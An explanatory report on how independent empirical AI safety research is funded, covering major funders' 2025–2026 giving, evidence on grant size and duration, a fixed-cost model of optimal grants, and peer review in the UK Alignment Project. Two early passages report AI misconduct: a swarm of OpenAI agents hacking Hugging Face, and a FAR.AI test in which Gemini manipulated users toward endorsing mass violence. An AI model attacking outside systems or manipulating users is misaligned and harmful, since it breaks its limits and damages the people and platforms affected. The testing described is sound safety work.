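# Funding mechanisms for independent empirical AI safety research

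## Independent AI safety research and who pays for it

AI safety research studies how AI systems could cause serious harm, through their own behaviour or through misuse, and how to prevent it. Companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do much of this research. Nonprofit laboratories, universities, small companies and individuals living on grants do the rest. This outside work counts as independent when no company whose models are under study controls the questions, the methods or the decision to publish. It counts as empirical when it relies on experiments or measurements, usually on working AI systems. Little of it earns revenue, so it depends on donors, foundations and governments, which choose whom to fund in very different ways.

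Alignment research studies whether an AI system does what its developers and users intend, and how to build one that does. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on computers by themselves) hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI called in two outside groups, including Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory. Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that the foundation Coefficient Giving helped to start Redwood and still funds it. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped conduct the investigation, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Such an investigation is only partly independent, because although Redwood has a funder other than OpenAI, anyone investigating a company's internal agents needs records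 that only the company holds.

Misuse research studies how people could use AI systems to cause harm and how to stop them. FAR.AI, another nonprofit laboratory, built a test of whether a model will try to talk a user into a harmful view when instructed to. Google's Gemini refused direct requests to endorse mass violence but would manipulate users into endorsing it. After FAR.AI disclosed the result, Google built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. This account comes from Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026), which explains why the charity then directed $500,000 to FAR.AI for further tests, this time for the European Union's AI Office.

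### What a small project costs

Salary is usually the largest item in a research budget, and other programmes' offers give a rough idea of the going rate. Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, is advertising AI fellowships for 2027 at $160,000, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of the field's funders. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that also makes grants, pays people between about $20,000 and $200,000 to move into full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity.

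Researchers who retrain a model, for instance to see whether a safeguard survives, have to rent specialised chips. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits on Tinker, the company's model-training service, for safety projects on models with downloadable weights. With closed models such as Gemini, researchers pay for each query, and a persuasion test needs a great many conversations, repeated whenever the company replaces the model. Misuse projects may also need to pay specialists, such as a biologist who can judge whether a model's advice on growing a pathogen would work. Mercor, a company with a platform of hired experts, has a $5 million safety fund whose listed uses include experts' time, researchers' hours, query costs and conference stipends.

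In a hypothetical budget, one researcher at the Schmidt rate costs $80,000 for six months. Adding the full Tinker credit brings the total to $130,000, and 10 percent overhead, the cap the Foresight Institute sets on its own AI grants, brings it to $143,000. This excludes paid queries and biologists' time. Real awards are of the same order. Founders Pledge directed $200,000 to Apart Research for a six-month team testing models for manipulation, and $63,000 to the EvalEval Coalition for a public dashboard of test results.

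A professor can spend a grant on students and computing because the university already supplies a salary, an office and a finance department that can receive the money. Ohio State University's *Event Recap* lists a $500,000 Schmidt Sciences award shared by three of its professors for AI safety research, and another of $92,364 to a single professor for work on the safety of language models. A researcher without a post also needs the grant to cover rent, tax and insurance, and has no job to go back to when it runs out. Many programmes cannot pay such a person. Mercor pays only institutions, and AI Forge, a joint programme of two US government agencies, funds only university-led projects. Even funders who want to make grants to individuals find it awkward. When the Long-Term Future Fund, for years a main source of such grants, closed in August 2026, its outgoing managers gave institutional friction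 over paying individuals as part of the reason.

### The funders in late 2026

Most of the money comes from a few very rich people. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, mainly gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, set up the giving behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The table gives Manifund's figures as of 1 November 2026, except for the government row, which comes from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

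| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | How the money finds projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Mostly its own staff's searches; some open calls |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | No application route |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Advice to large donors; occasional open calls |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Mostly its own searches |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | No unsolicited requests |
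| SFF | $35m | $64m | Rounds with several evaluators; faster grants by individuals |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Rounds with several evaluators; rolling applications |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | about $15m | $40m | No open application |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Open calls, mainly for academics |
| BlueDot Impact | close to $0 | $11m | Rolling applications for small grants |
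| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | about $10m | Rolling applications |
| Manifund | $6m | $8m | Public proposals; regrantors |
| Transformative AI Fund (successor to the Long-Term Future Fund) | $1.2m | $4m | Rolling applications |
| Governments: UK Alignment Project | no annual figure | £27m in total | Open call |

Few of these figures are firm. Manifund reached the $409 million for Coefficient by adding up two public lists of grants, $324.3 million from one fund and $85.0 million from another. Coefficient Giving reports committing $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and supporting the organisations they join). Manifund describes the $1 billion as an allocation to catastrophic risks in general, whereas Coefficient says it is on track to commit more than that to its AI work alone, with over $150 million for biosecurity on top. Commitments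 can also run for several years, so much less than $1 billion may be spent in the year it is committed.

Forecasts for the smaller funders are also uncertain. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* forecast about $350 million from Longview for 2026, but the current forecast is $200 million. SFF expected to distribute between $14 million and $28 million in its main 2026 round but recommended $63 million. Manifund's grants database, *Trace*, includes estimates for funders that do not report their giving and labels them as best guesses.

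Some money appears in the table twice. Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years, some of which BlueDot may regrant. AISTOF makes some of its grants through Manifund, and the Long-Term Future Fund put around $2 million of its last funds into Lightcone Commons. The British row overlaps with other rows and with industry funding. Its £27 million includes £5.6 million from OpenAI, and AISTOF and Schmidt Sciences are both partners. The totals also include policy work, training and advocacy. For example, two of the five grants that Founders Pledge announced for the first half of 2026 paid for political communications and coordination between organisations. An unknown fraction of the money in the table reaches independent experiments.

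Even so, only enormous errors would change the finding that Coefficient is the dominant funder. It accounts for about 72 percent of the 2025 column, or 69 percent if its own lower figure replaces Manifund's. Its share of the 2026 column falls to about 54 percent, largely because that column includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation that the foundation has yet to document publicly. Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants across biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and the effects of AI on young people. By November it had not published a list of these grants.

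Several funders that look like alternatives also get money from the same donors. Moskovitz is paying for $29 million of SFF's main 2026 round, nearly half, and both Moskovitz and Tallinn are backing Lightcone Commons. A grantee with several funders can likewise get most of its money from one. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among the principal supporters, but the grant record in Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* lists a single three-year grant of $28.7 million from Coefficient, which means the other supporters provided only a small part of the total.

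A single large funder can pay for things on a scale nobody else can, and its staff learn from hundreds of earlier grants. Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, makes the second point in Coefficient's favour and adds that funders have private information about how grantees are doing. But a large funder can also run short of staff. Coefficient closed an open call so that its grantmakers could spend their time creating new organisations, and Muehlhauser says that when it hires one grantmaker fewer, millions of dollars usually sit in an account for another year. A commenter asked how this could be true when five well-known safety organisations could each use another $10 million. Muehlhauser replied that some fall below Coefficient's bar for extra spending, some are waiting in a queue, and some want a wider mix of funders but find that money from anyone else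 is scarcer. That scarcity also matters a lot to researchers whom Coefficient turns down.

The fortunes behind the funding may also rise and fall together. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argued that scrutiny of AI companies was becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", because the next wave of donations depended on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public. Anthropic has since done so. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz's and Tallinn's wealth is already heavily tied to AI, so a crash would reduce the wealth of old and new donors at once. A commenter on Chen's draft thought this might not matter much, because safety funding would be less valuable if AI had stalled. This seems to underestimate the problem, because researchers would still need salaries and people could still misuse the models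 already in use.

Some funders limit their financial ties to AI companies. Astralis accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient says that when it invests in for-profit AI companies, it donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so that it has no financial interest in the firms its policy grants might affect. Neither rule addresses where the donors' own wealth is invested.

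### Five stages and five criteria

Every mechanism for distributing this money involves the same stages. Someone finds applicants, either through an open call or by seeking them out. Someone evaluates the proposals, and someone, not necessarily the same person, decides which to fund. At SFF, for example, evaluators recommend grants, while Tallinn and Moskovitz decide whether to fund them. Payment then requires legal checks and a recipient who can lawfully accept the money. Finally, someone should check what the grant achieved.

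Funding mechanisms differ mostly in who finds projects, judges them, decides which to fund, sends the money and checks the work, and in what order. A regrantor, a person outside the funder's staff with a budget to give away, finds and judges projects and decides alone which to fund. In a partial lottery, reviewers judge the proposals and a random draw settles part of the decision. Retroactive funding pays for work already done, so the work is checked before payment. A funder can be good at one stage and bad at the next, so one that decides within a week can still be slow overall if it then takes three months to send the money.

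Five criteria allow a fair comparison:

- Quality of selection is how much more the chosen projects achieve than the rejected ones would have achieved with the same money. What matters is the counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened with the grant and what would have happened without it. An excellent project that another funder was about to pay for adds little.
- Speed is the time from application to money in the recipient's account.
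- Openness to outsiders is the chance that a capable person whom the funder has never heard of will get a fair hearing. The OpenAI Foundation, Astralis and AISTOF expect to give away $390 million between them in 2026, and a stranger cannot apply to any of them.
- Accountability is whether people outside the funder can learn who decided, why, and what came of it, and whether anyone answers for a bad decision.
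- Cost of running includes staff, fees and reviewers' hours, and also the time of everyone who applies.

Funders tend to leave applicants' time out of the cost of distributing grants because they do not pay for it. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) puts the cost of using that platform at 3 percent of grants for the platform and 2 percent for the evaluators, or about $2.3 million on a $45 million round if nobody gets a discount. Those figures exclude applicants' time. In 2026, grantmaking.ai, an experiment housed at Manifund, received 581 applications and divided $1 million among 33 of them. If each application took one working day, the applicants together spent more than two years of work applying for that money.

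The criteria conflict. More reviewers may choose better, but they take longer and cost more. A funder that knows its grantees personally can move fast but is hard for a stranger to reach. The relative importance of these criteria depends on the grant. A $10,000 experiment hardly justifies a panel of five reviewers, but a $160 million grant probably does.

### Evidence from other sciences

AI safety funders have run few controlled tests of their own methods. The best evidence on how to choose research comes from metascience, the empirical study of how people fund, do and judge research. Most of this evidence concerns biomedicine, where agencies such as the US National Institutes of Health hold decades of applications and review scores. Researchers can compare these records with what the applicants later published. They usually measure success by citations, the number of later papers that refer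 to a given one.

Citations measure little of what safety research is meant to achieve. FAR.AI's persuasion test mattered because Google changed a model. EvalEval built a data standard for comparing test results, and CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, adopted it. An investigation like Redwood's may be useful as a warning to a few hundred readers who then act differently. All three might also attract citations, but the count would not measure what made them worth funding. Some misuse research could even get fewer citations when it is done well, since a team that finds a dangerous weakness may do best to tell the company and publish very little.

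Citations have an advantage over the alternatives because the funder does not write them. By contrast, the story about Google comes from a charity explaining its own grant. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* describes how $143,000 from four people in 2023 started Timaeus, a research group that later merged into Resolution, the recipient of a $160 million grant from Coefficient. The return is impressive if the first grant caused it, but Manifund chose the example while raising money for more regranting. Any measure that replaces citations needs to include failed grants.

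Timing is another difficulty. Apart's six months of tests were meant to be ready before 2 August 2026, when the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce its rules on advanced models. The same results in October would have been much less useful. A test of one version of Gemini also becomes less useful once Google replaces that version. Biomedical findings usually go out of date more slowly, and a citation count taken ten years later does not measure whether they arrived in time.

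The applicants differ as well. A typical biomedical applicant runs a university laboratory and can try another funder after a rejection, while many people in AI safety have no institution and, given Coefficient's share of the money, few other funders to try. A large agency also handles tens of thousands of applications a year, enough to detect modest effects, while Coefficient's two lists hold 232 grants for 2025. Its awards have ranged from $12,000 to $160 million, so a comparison of average results would depend heavily on a few very large ones.

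How well a finding carries over to AI safety research therefore depends on what the original study measured. Findings about whether two reviewers agree on a proposal, or how many hours a panel takes, probably transfer fairly well, because neither has much to do with whether the research produces a paper or a warning. A finding that one type of grant leads to more highly cited papers is weaker evidence, unless there is a separate reason to think the same grants would also produce better tools, or produce them sooner.

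## Grant size and duration

A funder with $1 million for misuse research could give 25 people $40,000 each, or give one team the whole amount. The better choice depends on how output grows with grant size. If doubling a grant less than doubles the output (diminishing returns), the funder gets more research by spreading the money. If four people working together can run experiments that none of them could run alone, the funder may get more by concentrating the money. The funder faces a similar choice about duration. At the $160,000 a year that Schmidt Sciences offers its fellows, $960,000 pays for twelve researchers for six months or two for three years.

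### The evidence for small grants

Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, studied 374 Canadian university researchers in animal biology, chemistry, and ecology and evolution. All held grants from NSERC, the main funder of basic science in Canada, to pay for supplies, fieldwork and students. Fortin and Currie compared four years of each researcher's grant money with four measures of output: papers, citations to those papers, citations to the most cited one, and the number of papers in roughly the top 5 percent of the field. They assumed that output is proportional to F^b, where F is the funding and a value of b below 1 means diminishing returns.

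In animal biology, the exponent b relating funding to papers published was 0.40, so a researcher with twice the money published about 32 percent more. Differences in funding explained at most 28 percent of the variation in output between researchers, and less than 10 percent of the variation in highly cited papers. Researchers whose grants grew did not, on average, publish more afterward. The best paper from one well-funded researcher drew 14 percent fewer citations than the best paper from a pair with half as much money each. Because researchers differ so much, funding a second one gives the funder another chance at a big success.

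The findings for total citations are weaker. Estimates of b were between 0.73 and 1.14, and Fortin and Currie could not rule out a b of 1 in any of the three fields. A b of 1 would mean that grant size makes no difference to output per dollar.

These are only correlations, and they may make small grants look more productive than they are. Fortin and Currie credited each NSERC grant with everything the researcher published, regardless of who paid for it. They argue that this could overturn their conclusion only if researchers with small NSERC grants tended to get more money elsewhere. But other funding can have a similar effect even if every researcher gets the same amount. Suppose a university spends $100,000 a year on each professor's salary and laboratory, and output is exactly proportional to total spending. Doubling a professor's grant from $20,000 to $40,000 raises total spending from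 $120,000 to $140,000, and so raises output by only 17 percent. Someone who looked only at the grant would see steeply diminishing returns where there are none. An independent researcher has no university paying the first $100,000, so a funder cannot expect a small grant to produce as much as it would for a professor.

*The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics* (Ohniwa, Takeyasu and Hibino, 2023) measured output by emerging keywords, which are subject terms whose use in the medical database PubMed was growing unusually fast. This is closer to a measure of new ideas than citations are. The study took 182,810 grants that began between 1991 and 2013 and counted these keywords in the lead researcher's papers over the next six years. Researchers with larger grants generally produced more of them, but output per yen was highest for grants under 5 million yen (roughly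 $45,000 at the exchange rates of the time). However, the grants pay none of the lead researcher's salary, and even the smallest is credited with six years of a professor's papers. The study also left out papers by other researchers on the same grant, which counts against large grants.

American evidence is more relevant, because grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) often pay part of the lead researcher's salary. *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding to maximize its return* (Wahls, 2018) describes two internal NIH studies. In the first, a researcher's first R01 (the standard NIH project grant, about $200,000 a year before overheads) led to about five papers, while a third R01 led to about one more. The second study measured citations, adjusted for field and for the age of the paper. By that measure, an extra dollar had the most effect when a researcher had about $400,000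 a year, including overheads, and only 25 to 40 percent as much effect at $200,000 and at $800,000.

Wahls calls $400,000 the sweet spot and wants NIH to keep every investigator's funding between $200,000 and $800,000. Taken literally, though, the result favours grants somewhat above $400,000. Average output per dollar peaks later than the return on an extra dollar, because the average keeps rising as long as the next dollar achieves more than the average dollar so far. Returns also seem to diminish for whole institutions. Marginal Revolution's *Is NIH funding seeing diminishing returns?* (2018) quotes a study of institutions receiving between $3 million and $440 million a year from NIH, in which the better-funded ones produced fewer papers and citations per dollar.

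The best size probably varies by field. *How large of a grant size is appropriate?* (Duan, 2022) examined 739 projects that China's National Natural Science Foundation funded in 2011, when it raised its average grant from 350,000 to 590,000 yuan. Duan measured output by papers and citations, and compared each project with the most productive ones that had similar budgets and teams. Physics projects looked too big. They averaged 658,000 yuan and seven people, but about 600,000 yuan and four people would have been more productive. Geography projects would have gained from more money, and management projects from more people but not more money. These are correlations too, and Duan excluded every project that produced nothing, so the results don't account for failures. The physics grants also ranged only from 450,000 to 760,000 yuan, so they are weak evidence about the effect of giving someone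 ten times as much.

NIH has twice tried to act on evidence of this kind. In 2017 it proposed limiting each investigator to the equivalent of three R01s, but dropped the plan about a month later after leading researchers and universities protested. It revived the idea in June 2026. *The NIH is proposing a grant cap that could help some labs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports the agency's estimates that a limit of two grants would let it support 5,230 more lead researchers, while a limit of four would let it support 1,900 more. Donna Ginther, who co-wrote one of the papers NIH cites, told Rock-Torcivia that a cap made sense if the aim was to fund younger investigators, but that losing a single grant could force a smaller laboratory to close.

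The Good Science Project's *Should We Limit the Number of Grants Per Researcher?* objects that the studies behind the proposed limit are correlational and count papers and citations, whereas NIH exists to make progress against disease. It suggests an experiment that would randomly assign proposals to two tracks, one of which favours people with few or no grants, and compare the results. This suggestion seems clearly right, and NIH is big enough to run the experiment. Lotteries between similar proposals, such as the one New Zealand's Health Research Council runs, can show whether a grant helps, but not whether a larger one would have helped more.

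### The case for large and long grants

*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues, 2025) points out that small grants cannot pay for some kinds of research, such as work that needs telescopes, particle accelerators or supercomputers. Its other reasons for larger grants are that a few scientists produce a large share of the important work, that past performance predicts future performance fairly well, and that small groups may lack the mix of people needed for a breakthrough. It also reports that most studies find diminishing returns past a certain size, but none of these studies randomised the funding, so they do not support strong causal claims. The review leans towards offering a range of sizes, with more of the money in smaller grants.

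Independent AI safety projects have upfront costs before they produce any results. For example, a team testing whether models help people grow pathogens needs a biologist, an engineer, secure computers and a set of test questions. Half of that team would probably produce much less than half of the results. Once the tests exist, running them on the next model costs little by comparison, which is a reason to keep the team together.

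The most impressive evidence for long, generous support comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American research organisation. It typically appoints biologists for five years, usually renews them at least once, and lets them change direction when an idea fails. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009; published in the RAND Journal of Economics in 2011) compared 73 scientists whom Hughes appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes, who depended on NIH grants that typically lasted three to five years. The study gave more weight to prize winners whose records resembled those of the Hughes scientists, then compared how each group's output changed.

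On this comparison, a Hughes appointment led scientists to publish 39 percent more papers overall and 97 percent more papers in the top 1 percent by citations. The Hughes scientists also published 35 percent more papers that did worse than their own least successful earlier work. If Hughes had only picked better scientists, one would expect more hits but not more flops, so the appointments may have encouraged scientists to take risks.

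The two groups' output did not diverge until four or five years after the appointments, so a funder who judged them at the end of a three-year grant would have seen no benefit. Hughes seems to have allowed for this delay. It ended about 16 percent of appointments at the first review and 28 percent at the second, and a scientist's publications had little effect on the decision until the second review.

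Hughes did not appoint people at random, however, and Azoulay and colleagues concede that its judges may have spotted scientists who were about to branch out anyway. The appointments combined long funding with more money, expert feedback and freedom to change topic, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of duration from the rest. Per dollar, the Hughes scientists published no more papers than NIH grantees. The programme also took only people of exceptional promise, and its reviews took a lot of senior scientists' time. Azoulay and colleagues mention one study with a stronger design. Jacob and Lefgren (2007) used the cut-off in NIH's scoring and found that R01 money had a small effect on citations, often indistinguishable from zero. One possible reason is that NIH's rejected applicants find money elsewhere, which is harder in AI safety.

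In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) separated the effects of size and duration, but only for hypothetical grants. They asked American professors how a grant would change their work, varying its amount and length at random. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but not other professors. Larger grants pushed people towards expanding existing projects, while smaller ones pushed them towards new topics. All of these effects were small. Changing a grant by a realistic 15 to 30 percent moved the share of professors choosing a given strategy by one or two percentage points. The average professor would give up only about $50,000 of the grant for an extra year to spend it.

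That last figure does not apply to independent researchers. A professor who gets an extra year without extra money still has a salary, but someone who lives on the grant would have to survive two years on one year's pay. The finding about tenure could mean that long grants are wasted on people without secure jobs, or that a long enough grant would provide the missing security. Myers and Tham surveyed only professors, so their results cannot show which is true.

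In AI safety, a detailed three-year plan may be out of date within months. This is a further argument against long grants, but it applies mainly to those that fix the experiments in advance. A funder can instead commit to a team for three years and let it choose a new question whenever a new model comes out, much as Hughes does with its biologists.

### A model with a fixed cost

In a simple model, start-up costs favor larger grants and diminishing returns favor smaller ones. Suppose that a grant of x dollars yields an output of (x − c)^a. The fixed cost, c, is what a project must spend before it produces any results, for instance on building a test and arranging access to a model. Spending beyond c has diminishing returns because a is between 0 and 1.

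Output per dollar is (x − c)^a / x. It peaks where one more dollar adds exactly as much as the average dollar:

a(x − c)^(a − 1) = (x − c)^a / x

Dividing both sides by (x − c)^(a − 1) gives ax = x − c, so the best grant is

x = c / (1 − a)

If c is $20,000, the most efficient grant is $40,000 when a is 0.5 and $100,000 when a is 0.8. These values are illustrative, since nobody seems to have measured c or a for AI safety projects. Without a fixed cost, the smallest grant would always be the most efficient.

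A funder who is unsure of the numbers should err on the large side. If the best grant is $40,000, a grant of $20,000 produces nothing because the fixed cost uses it up, while a grant of $60,000 produces 94 percent of the maximum output per dollar. The gain from splitting a budget into smaller grants also depends heavily on a. When a is 0.5, a budget of $1 million produces 3.6 times as much in 25 grants of $40,000 as in a single grant. When a is 0.8, ten grants of $100,000 produce only about 1.3 times as much as one grant of $1 million.

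If the funder also spends a fixed amount k on evaluating and paying each grant, the best grant size rises to (c + ak) / (1 − a). With k at $10,000, the two best sizes become $50,000 and $140,000.

The formula c / (1 − a) gives the right grant for every applicant when all are equally good. If they differ in quality, q, and output is q(x − c)^a, it gives the right grant only for the weakest applicant worth funding. Better applicants should get more, because the funder does best when an extra dollar would achieve the same with every grantee. At a = 0.5, the weakest applicant should get $40,000 and someone twice as good should get $100,000. At a = 0.8, those grants rise to $100,000 and about $2.6 million. How much to concentrate money on the best applicants is therefore very sensitive to how fast returns diminish.

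All this assumes that the funder can tell who is better, so the case for large grants depends partly on how well funders can judge proposals. Suppose a = 0.5 and an applicant may be twice as good as the others or no better. If the funder gives this person $100,000 and they are twice as good, the money achieves 14 percent more than it would have as a $40,000 grant with the other $60,000 spread among ordinary applicants. If they are no better, it achieves 20 percent less. The larger grant is the better choice only if the funder is right more than half of the time, and a funder who thinks the two possibilities equally likely would do best to give $65,000.

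### Average grants in AI safety

Most of the averages in the table are totals from Manifund's digest of funders divided by the number of grants or projects. The Alignment Project's average is about £450,000, which implies around 60 grants from its £27 million.

| Programme | Period | Grants or projects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot rapid grants | To November 2026 | 1,181 | $3,000 |
| grantmaking.ai | 2026 round | 33 | $30,303 |
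| Manifund | 2026 to November | 167 | $42,000 |
| BlueDot career transition grants | To November 2026 | 95 | $59,500 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 2025 announcement | 27 | $370,000 |
| SFF | 2026 main round | 115 | $549,000 |
| Alignment Project | One pool | About 60 | £450,000 |
| Coefficient Giving | 2025 | 232 | $1.8 million |

Average grant sizes can be misleading. The average across BlueDot's two programmes is about $7,000, which describes neither programme well. Coefficient's average rose to about $3.3 million for the 88 grants it had listed for 2026, but that list omitted the $160 million grant for Resolution and a grant of more than $70 million over two years to Redwood. The Resolution grant alone was at least 17 times the total of BlueDot's 1,276 grants.

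Much of the difference in size reflects what the grants pay for. At $160,000 per researcher per year, SFF's average grant covers about three researchers for one year, and Coefficient's covers nearly four for three years, before any other costs. BlueDot's $3,000 would cover less than a week and a half of one researcher's time. It suits someone who already has a salary and needs money for model queries or travel, and rapid grants also cover events. It would not pay for an independent experiment from scratch.

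The $30,303 average at grantmaking.ai is the hardest to judge. In the model with a $20,000 fixed cost, a grant of this size produces 95 percent of the maximum output per dollar if a is 0.5, but only 64 percent if a is 0.8. If the fixed cost were $35,000, which is quite possible for a researcher who has to pay rent while building a test, the grant would produce nothing.

Small grants also require short applications. Gigerenzer and colleagues cite a survey in which lead researchers spent an average of 116 hours on each proposal to the US National Science Foundation. grantmaking.ai had nearly 18 applications for every grant, so if each had taken that long, applicants would together have spent about 2,000 hours per award, or a year of full-time work for $30,303. BlueDot's form for rapid grants takes about 15 minutes. Large funders are limited by their own staff's time. Coefficient, already short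 of grantmakers, would have to make about 33,000 grants of $30,303 to give away $1 billion.

A funder can offer more than one grant size. Gigerenzer and colleagues propose offering two in the same call, one at the current maximum and one at half that or less, with the same total budget for each. Without this kind of division, nearly everyone asks for close to the maximum. A 2026 call on the safety of interacting AI agents, from Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and others, similarly had one tier of up to $300,000 and another of $300,000 to $1 million, both for one to two years. However, too many people may apply for the smaller grants because they expect better odds, which would make those odds worse.

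### From pilot to multi-year support

Funders can also work around the problem by starting with small pilot grants and giving more to the projects that go well. This helps a funder who cannot tell good applicants from ordinary ones in advance, provided the pilot reveals the difference.

Suppose a funder has $700,000 for ten applicants, five of whom are twice as good as the rest, with a = 0.5 and a fixed cost of $20,000 per applicant. The funder could give everyone $70,000, or give everyone $40,000 and then another $60,000 to the five who turn out to be better. The second plan costs the same and produces about 5 percent more. But if the better researchers take other jobs during a gap between the grants, and have to pay the fixed cost again to rebuild their tests, the second plan produces 6 percent less than the first.

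Several funders now offer parts of such a sequence. BlueDot follows its rapid grants with seed grants of $20,000 to $200,000 for six to twelve months, and offers to introduce grantees to Coefficient and Longview. In September 2026, Coefficient launched Project Tailwind for founders of new safety organisations. Its funding starts at $200,000 and has three tiers, the highest running from $20 million to over $200 million. SFF makes quick Speculation Grants, which also guarantee that an application is eligible for the next main round. More than 95 percent of the applications its evaluators considered in past rounds had already received a Speculation Grant.

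A researcher could use these programmes to grow a project from a few thousand dollars to many millions, but only if they want to found an organisation. A researcher who has run a good six-month pilot and wants to continue it alone for two more years has fewer funding options. The Transformative AI Fund typically gives between $10,000 and $150,000 and rarely more than $300,000, while two years at the Schmidt rate cost $320,000, excluding computing costs. Manifund's grants go up to $500,000, but its average grant of $42,000 would cover only about three months at that rate.

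The right criteria for judging a pilot depend on the project. Six months is long enough to learn whether a manipulation test gives consistent results or whether a safeguard survives retraining, but far too short to learn whether an unusual line of research will succeed, as the Hughes scientists' first four years suggest. A funder who demands impressive findings from every pilot will end up with researchers who choose easy questions. For riskier work, it would be better to ask whether the researcher ran the experiments competently and learned from them, even if the original idea failed.

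The funder also has to decide early whether to continue funding. When Hughes ends an appointment, it keeps paying for two years so that the scientist can find other money without closing the laboratory. Few AI safety funders could afford to do the same after a $40,000 pilot, since even three months of bridging pay would cost another $40,000 at the Schmidt rate. It is much cheaper to review a six-month project in its fourth month and give the answer before the money runs out.

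## Open calls judged by peer review

The case for large grants depends partly on how well a funder can tell strong applicants from ordinary ones. Most public science agencies rely on peer review for this. They publish an open call, to which anyone eligible may apply, and ask other researchers to score the proposals. This gives researchers the funder doesn't know a chance at funding, but it requires many reviewers, and AI safety has few.

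### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) opened the Alignment Project, an open call judged by peer review, on 30 July 2025 on behalf of a coalition of governments, companies and foundations. The call drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The funded projects come from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

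In the first stage, applicants had until 10 September to send an expression of interest, a short proposal with a rough budget. AISI's *How to apply* lists five criteria. A proposal had to be relevant to the project's research priorities, feasible within its time and budget, innovative, and actionable, meaning that other people could use the results. The team also had to be capable of doing the work. After staff checked eligibility, advisers called Research Sponsors judged each proposal. An application had to meet all five criteria to succeed, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025).

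Shortlisted applicants then spent three or four weeks improving their plans and budgets with a Research Sponsor. A separate panel of experts reviewed the full applications, and a selection board decided which to fund. AISI kept the sponsors off the panel because they might have favoured projects they had helped to write. Each funder in the coalition, which includes OpenAI, could also score applications by its own criteria.

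About one in eight expressions of interest made the shortlist, and nearly six in ten shortlisted applicants got a grant, so about 94 percent of the rejections came in the first stage. The sponsors, working from short documents, therefore had much more influence than the expert panel over which projects AISI funded. AISI had planned to announce the shortlist only about a week after the deadline.

Reviewers who score a proposal on five criteria may not be making five separate judgements. *Rebuilding the Assessment System*, from the Innovation and Research Caucus, reports that an audit of 34,869 assessments at Innovate UK, the British innovation agency, found that its ten criteria worked as a single judgement. Presumably, assessors who liked a proposal scored it well on every criterion.

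The call was fairly open to people outside universities. Lead applicants needed an employment contract with a host organisation, which ruled out most PhD students, but AISI offered to pair independent researchers with a host. It warned career changers that approval was less likely without evidence of successful work in the field. It gave no individual feedback to applicants who missed the shortlist, but invited them to revise their proposals for later rounds. The government then promised a second round for summer 2026, but AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

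### How much reviewers agree

The usual measure of agreement is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation in review scores that comes from differences between proposals. Suppose each proposal has a true score, the average it would get from an unlimited number of reviewers. If true scores have variance V and a single reviewer's errors have variance E, the ICC of one review is

r = V / (V + E)

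An ICC of 1 means perfect consistency, and an ICC of 0.25 means that three-quarters of the variation comes from something other than the proposals. Averaging k independent reviews divides the error variance by k, so the ICC of the average is

R = V / (V + E/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This relation, the Spearman–Brown formula, explains why published figures for the reliability of peer review can look contradictory. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and analysed the 89,284 that remained after they removed incomplete records and applications without at least two comparable reviews. For the same set of reviews, the ICC of a single review was between 0.18 and 0.29, while the ICC of an application's average score was between 0.50 and 0.65. At the Norwegian Cancer Society, for example, a single review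 had an ICC of 0.29, and averaging the usual four or five raised it to 0.65.

The ICC also depends on how much the proposals differ. Reviewers at the Foundation Dam, a Norwegian health funder, disagreed least of the four groups, with scores that were on average 0.54 points from each application's mean on a seven-point scale. Yet Dam had the lowest ICC, because its applications all got similar scores and small errors were enough to change their ranking.

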